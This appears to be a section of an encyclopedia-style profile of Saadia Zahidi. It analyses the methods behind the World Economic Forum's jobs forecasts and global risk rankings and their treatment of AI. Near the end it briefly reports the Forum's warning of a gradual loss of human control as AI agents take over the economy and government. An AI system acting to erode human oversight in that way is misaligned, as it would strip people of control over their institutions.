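IATA is probably right that Zahidi founded the centre, at least in the sense of being its first head. According to the World Economic Forum's *Dialogue Series on New Economic and Social Frontiers* (2019), the centre was already running expert discussions in September 2018. The Forum promoted her that year, and no earlier head appears in the record. But the centre's two best-known series are older than it is. The Future of Jobs survey dates from 2015 and the Global Risks Report from 2006. The Forum credits her with founding the Future of Jobs series but not the Global Risks Report.

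The centre's early white paper set out the four questions about the digital economy that Zahidi raised with Arab News in January 2019, along with a wide range of possible answers to each. On platforms, the World Economic Forum's *Four ways we can fix economics in 2019* lists options from adapting existing rules to completely overhauling regulation. On safety nets, the options range from enforcing current employment law to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

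The Forum ranked none of these options, which makes the paper a useful overview of the debate. It also meant that the Forum, which is funded by companies, did not have to say whether some companies have too much power.

### How employers' answers become 170 million jobs

The latest Future of Jobs Report, from January 2025, forecasts that the world will create 170 million jobs and lose 92 million by 2030, a net gain of 78 million. These figures start from a survey of 1,043 employers with 14.1 million employees between them. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) explains how the Forum gets from one to the other:

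1. Each employer names up to five roles in each of four groups: main roles it expects to grow, main roles it expects to shrink, main roles it expects to stay stable, and small but strategic roles it expects to grow.
2. It estimates what share of its workforce each group makes up, and how much the growing and shrinking groups will change by 2030.
3. The Forum averages the answers for each role, counting "stable" as zero, to get a percentage change.
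4. It multiplies that percentage by the number of employees in the occupation worldwide, using data from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency.

If employers expect an occupation with 20 million employees to shrink by 10%, for example, the Forum counts 2 million lost jobs.

The fourth step extrapolates a long way from the survey data. The forecast covers 1.18 billion employees, so each employee in the surveyed companies represents about 84 worldwide. The Forum aimed the survey at companies with at least 500 employees and describes small businesses as outside its scope. But the ILO's totals include people who work for small businesses, so the Forum in effect assumes that small businesses will hire and fire in the same way as large ones. The ILO also has no figures by occupation for China, so the Forum assumes that China has the same mix of jobs as everywhere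 else. The forecast leaves out another 1.58 billion employees because too few employers gave answers about their roles.

The net gain is also modest. An extra 78 million jobs on a base of 1.18 billion is 6.6% over five years, or about 1.3% a year. World employment grew at roughly that rate between 2000 and 2019, largely because the population grew. This suggests the large employers expected job growth to continue much as before, with a lot of movement between occupations.

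### Can anyone check the forecasts?

The Forum has now published five of these forecasts, and the net figure has changed sign three times.

| Edition | Forecast to | Employers surveyed | Jobs created | Jobs lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2020 | 371 | 2 million | 7.1 million | −5.1 million |
| 2018 | 2022 | 313 | 133 million | 75 million | +58 million |
| 2020 | 2025 | 291 | 97 million | 85 million | +12 million |
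| 2023 | 2027 | 803 | 69 million | 83 million | −14 million |
| 2025 | 2030 | 1,043 | 170 million | 92 million | +78 million |

The totals are not directly comparable, because the Forum changed its method and the number of workers covered. The 2016 edition looked at 15 economies, while the 2023 forecast applied to 673 million employees. Percentages are easier to compare. The net change went from a loss of 2% in 2023 to a gain of about 7% in 2025, but jobs created and lost together came to 23% of the total in 2023 and 22% in 2025. The World Economic Forum's *The World in Numbers*, a panel session with Zahidi, rounded this up to "a quarter of jobs". Employers seem fairly consistent about how much will change, but much less so about whether there will be more jobs or fewer.

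Three of the five target dates have passed, but nobody can properly check the forecasts. Official statistics record how many people work in an occupation, but not how many jobs were lost to automation rather than a recession. The pandemic made the forecasts even harder to check. The ILO estimates that the world lost working hours equal to 255 million full-time jobs in 2020, far more than the 5 million that the Forum had forecast in 2016.

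Narrower claims are easier to test. Recent editions predict fewer bank tellers and data-entry clerks, which can be checked against employment figures in 2030. The Forum could also compare companies' answers with their later headcounts to see how well employers predict their own hiring.

### How much of this is about AI

Employers' answers in the 2025 report implied that AI and information processing would displace 9 million jobs, about a tenth of the 92 million lost jobs, and create 11 million. The World Economic Forum lists technological change, trade conflict, economic uncertainty, ageing populations and the shift to green energy as the main causes of change.

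The Forum's own page for a 2026 Davos session on AI and productivity wrongly cites the 92 million among the Forum's examples of "forecasts of AI's impact". The risk report that Zahidi's centre published in January 2026 also wrongly gives the 170 million and 92 million as an estimate of AI's effect on the labour market.

The survey's timing matters more for AI than for the other causes. Employers answered between May and September 2024, before most of them had any experience of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Their guess of 9 million jobs lost may be far too low, and their guess of 11 million new jobs is just as uncertain.

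The National's *The future of work isn't about jobs* (2025) objects that the whole exercise treats the job as "a fixed star" around which the economy will always turn. This is a fair criticism of the headline totals, but less fair to the centre's work as a whole, since its 2019 white paper discussed how to protect workers without steady jobs.

In January 2026 the Forum tried a different approach with *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy*, a set of scenarios for AI and talent in 2030. Zahidi explained the idea on the Forum's Radio Davos podcast later that year. The scenarios vary how fast AI advances and spreads through the economy, and how fast people learn new skills. The four combinations range from fast AI with a prepared workforce to slow AI with an unprepared one. Scenarios suit the subject better than a single total, given how often the total has changed sign. But these four cover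 nearly every outcome, so they can't be wrong.

### How the Global Risks Report ranks risks

For the latest edition of the Global Risks Report, the World Economic Forum asked experts and leaders in August and September 2025 about 33 risks, from inflation to nuclear weapons. They scored the severity of each from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. The Forum then ranked the risks by the simple average of their scores. It used 1,302 responses in all, but only 1,105 people scored severity.

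A high rank therefore means respondents expect a risk to do a lot of damage. It doesn't measure damage already done, and the severity question doesn't cover likelihood. The answers also depend on who responds. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), 56% of respondents lived in Europe or Northern America and 38% worked in business. Southern and Eastern Asia has more than two-fifths of the world's people but supplied 13% of respondents.

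The table shows where two of the technological risks ranked in the last three editions.

| Edition | Misinformation and disinformation, two years | Misinformation and disinformation, ten years | Adverse outcomes of AI, two years | Adverse outcomes of AI, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1st | 5th | About 30th | 6th |
| 2025 | 1st | 5th | About 30th | 6th |
| 2026 | 2nd | 4th | 30th | 5th |

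In 2026, "geoeconomic confrontation", meaning countries' use of tariffs, sanctions and similar measures against each other, replaced misinformation as the top-ranked risk. Respondents were not necessarily less worried about misinformation, because its rank could fall if they became more worried about another risk.

Respondents to the Forum's survey scored misinformation as a single category, with no separate score for misinformation made with AI. The Forum defines the category as persistent false information, deliberate or not, that spreads widely and makes people distrust facts and authority. This can include AI-generated falsehoods, a politician's lies on television or a false rumour forwarded by a neighbour. Some headlines in January 2024 therefore went further than the survey when they called AI-powered misinformation the world's biggest short-term threat.

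The overlap also makes AI's low two-year rank hard to interpret. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents either saw AI's dangers as distant or had already counted them under misinformation and war. Another question in the same survey suggests a third possibility, that a small group was very worried while most were not. Asked to pick the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, 4% of respondents chose AI, which is only about 50 people but enough to rank it 8th. Averaging everyone's scores, as the two-year ranking does, would hide such a group.

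### Critics of the misinformation ranking

With Russia fighting in Ukraine, many people found it odd in 2024 that misinformation ranked above war between states, which came fifth. The researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had already argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that it would matter little if AI made falsehoods easier to produce. They wrote that most people see very little misinformation and those who seek it out already have plenty, so demand rather than supply limits how much people consume.

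Ullrich Ecker and colleagues defended the concern in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think* (2024), pointing to harms such as vaccine refusal and the belief that the 2020 American election was stolen. Both sides could be right, since false stories can do serious harm even if AI doesn't make them much worse. The Forum's survey cannot settle the dispute because it records people's fears rather than the effects of misinformation.

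Zahidi answers such criticism by saying that the report was never meant as a forecast. In her preface to the 2026 edition, she wrote that it "does not offer predictions" but gives a range of possible futures to help leaders prevent the worst. At the launch, though, she called it "an early warning system", according to the World Economic Forum, and such a system is useful only if its warnings have some connection to what happens later.

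The survey's record on that test is mixed at best. In January 2020, weeks before the pandemic, respondents ranked infectious diseases 10th by impact, and a year later they ranked them first. Geoeconomic confrontation rose from 9th to 1st in the two-year ranking after a year of tariff disputes. The survey seems to reflect what has just frightened well-informed people, which is useful to know but usually too late to serve as a warning.

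### What Zahidi says about AI herself

Zahidi's fullest statement on AI is *The Real Economics of AI and Jobs*, an article TIME published during the Davos meeting in January 2026. According to the Forum's notice of the article, the views are hers alone, but she also speaks for the Forum in the article, calling it "optimistic" that new jobs will outnumber lost ones in the near term.

She argues that people pay too much attention to AI. Steam power, electricity and personal computers took 20 to 40 years to change labour markets widely, and the internet and shipping containers took 10 to 20. She expects AI to spread faster than any of these, but thinks trade and demographics could affect jobs just as much or more. In Ciudad Juárez, a Mexican factory city on the American border, uncertainty over tariffs and the resulting fall in trade eliminated an estimated 64,000 jobs between 2023 and 2025.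 Ageing countries that restrict immigration, such as Japan, have more reason to automate. Developing countries, by contrast, have 1.2 billion young people due to start work in the next decade.

The examples show that trade and ageing matter, but she gives no comparable figure for AI, so we cannot tell whether they matter as much. Her point about young people is stronger. It also reveals a gap in her centre's evidence, because the Future of Jobs survey leaves out small firms and informal jobs, where many of those 1.2 billion will work.

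On the podcast she said that AI's effects were arriving "a little bit slower than we might have all thought", though still faster than schools and governments could adapt. She was talking about how soon companies would see higher productivity. The other guest, Ravi Kumar, runs Cognizant, a technology services company that sells AI projects. He said that changes Cognizant had expected by 2030 had already come in 2026, with AI now affecting 93% of jobs. His claim is compatible with hers, because he was counting jobs in which AI could do some of the tasks, and he agreed that companies were getting far less out of AI than it could already do.

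She also described three views on why companies were hiring fewer beginners. Some people see the first sign of mass job losses, some expect AI to create more entry-level work, and others think companies are just cutting costs in a weak economy. She did not choose between them, but called overall job growth "very likely".

Her remedy is training, one of five approaches to job creation in the 2019 white paper. She told the podcast that a basic understanding of AI takes about 30 hours of study and real proficiency at least 137. Large employers expect that 11 of every 100 workers will not get the retraining they need, and she concluded that at least 11% of the world's workforce will need help to move, probably to another industry. Treating 11% as a minimum is sensible, because most companies can afford less training than large ones. To pay for training, she pointed to money that governments and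 companies already spend, which she said they could connect better to universities. Kumar wanted a temporary tax on AI that replaces workers. Zahidi mentioned this as one idea among several but did not back it.

She calls investing in people alongside technology the "only no-regret move" in the scenarios. That is convincing if AI spreads slowly, since 60% to 70% of business leaders have complained for a decade that they can't find skilled entry-level workers. It is weakest if AI improves very fast, because retraining helps only if people can still do the new work better or more cheaply than AI. In her centre's risk report, the World Economic Forum warns that if AI approaches general intelligence, the time to adapt could shrink from years to months, and owners of capital would take most of the gains. The Forum calls for new systems of tax and redistribution as well as rapid retraining, which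 is a broader answer than Zahidi gives in her article.

The same chapter also describes AI errors that could start a war within seconds, and calls a loss of control to AI systems "the ultimate threat to societies". It describes a gradual loss, in which AI agents take over more of the economy and government while companies use AI to build better AI and stop understanding how it works.

Zahidi has said little in public about losing control of AI, or about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Her preface to the report mentions "anxiety" about AI's long-term effects but not loss of control, and neither subject comes up in her TIME article or her remarks on the podcast. The report carries a disclaimer that its conclusions do not necessarily represent the Forum's views, so its warning is poor evidence of what she thinks. In her statement at the 2026 launch,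 she mentioned "unchecked technology" as one danger among several. In her 2024 launch statement, when misinformation first ranked top, she blamed its spread on political instability, extreme weather and economic uncertainty, and did not mention AI.
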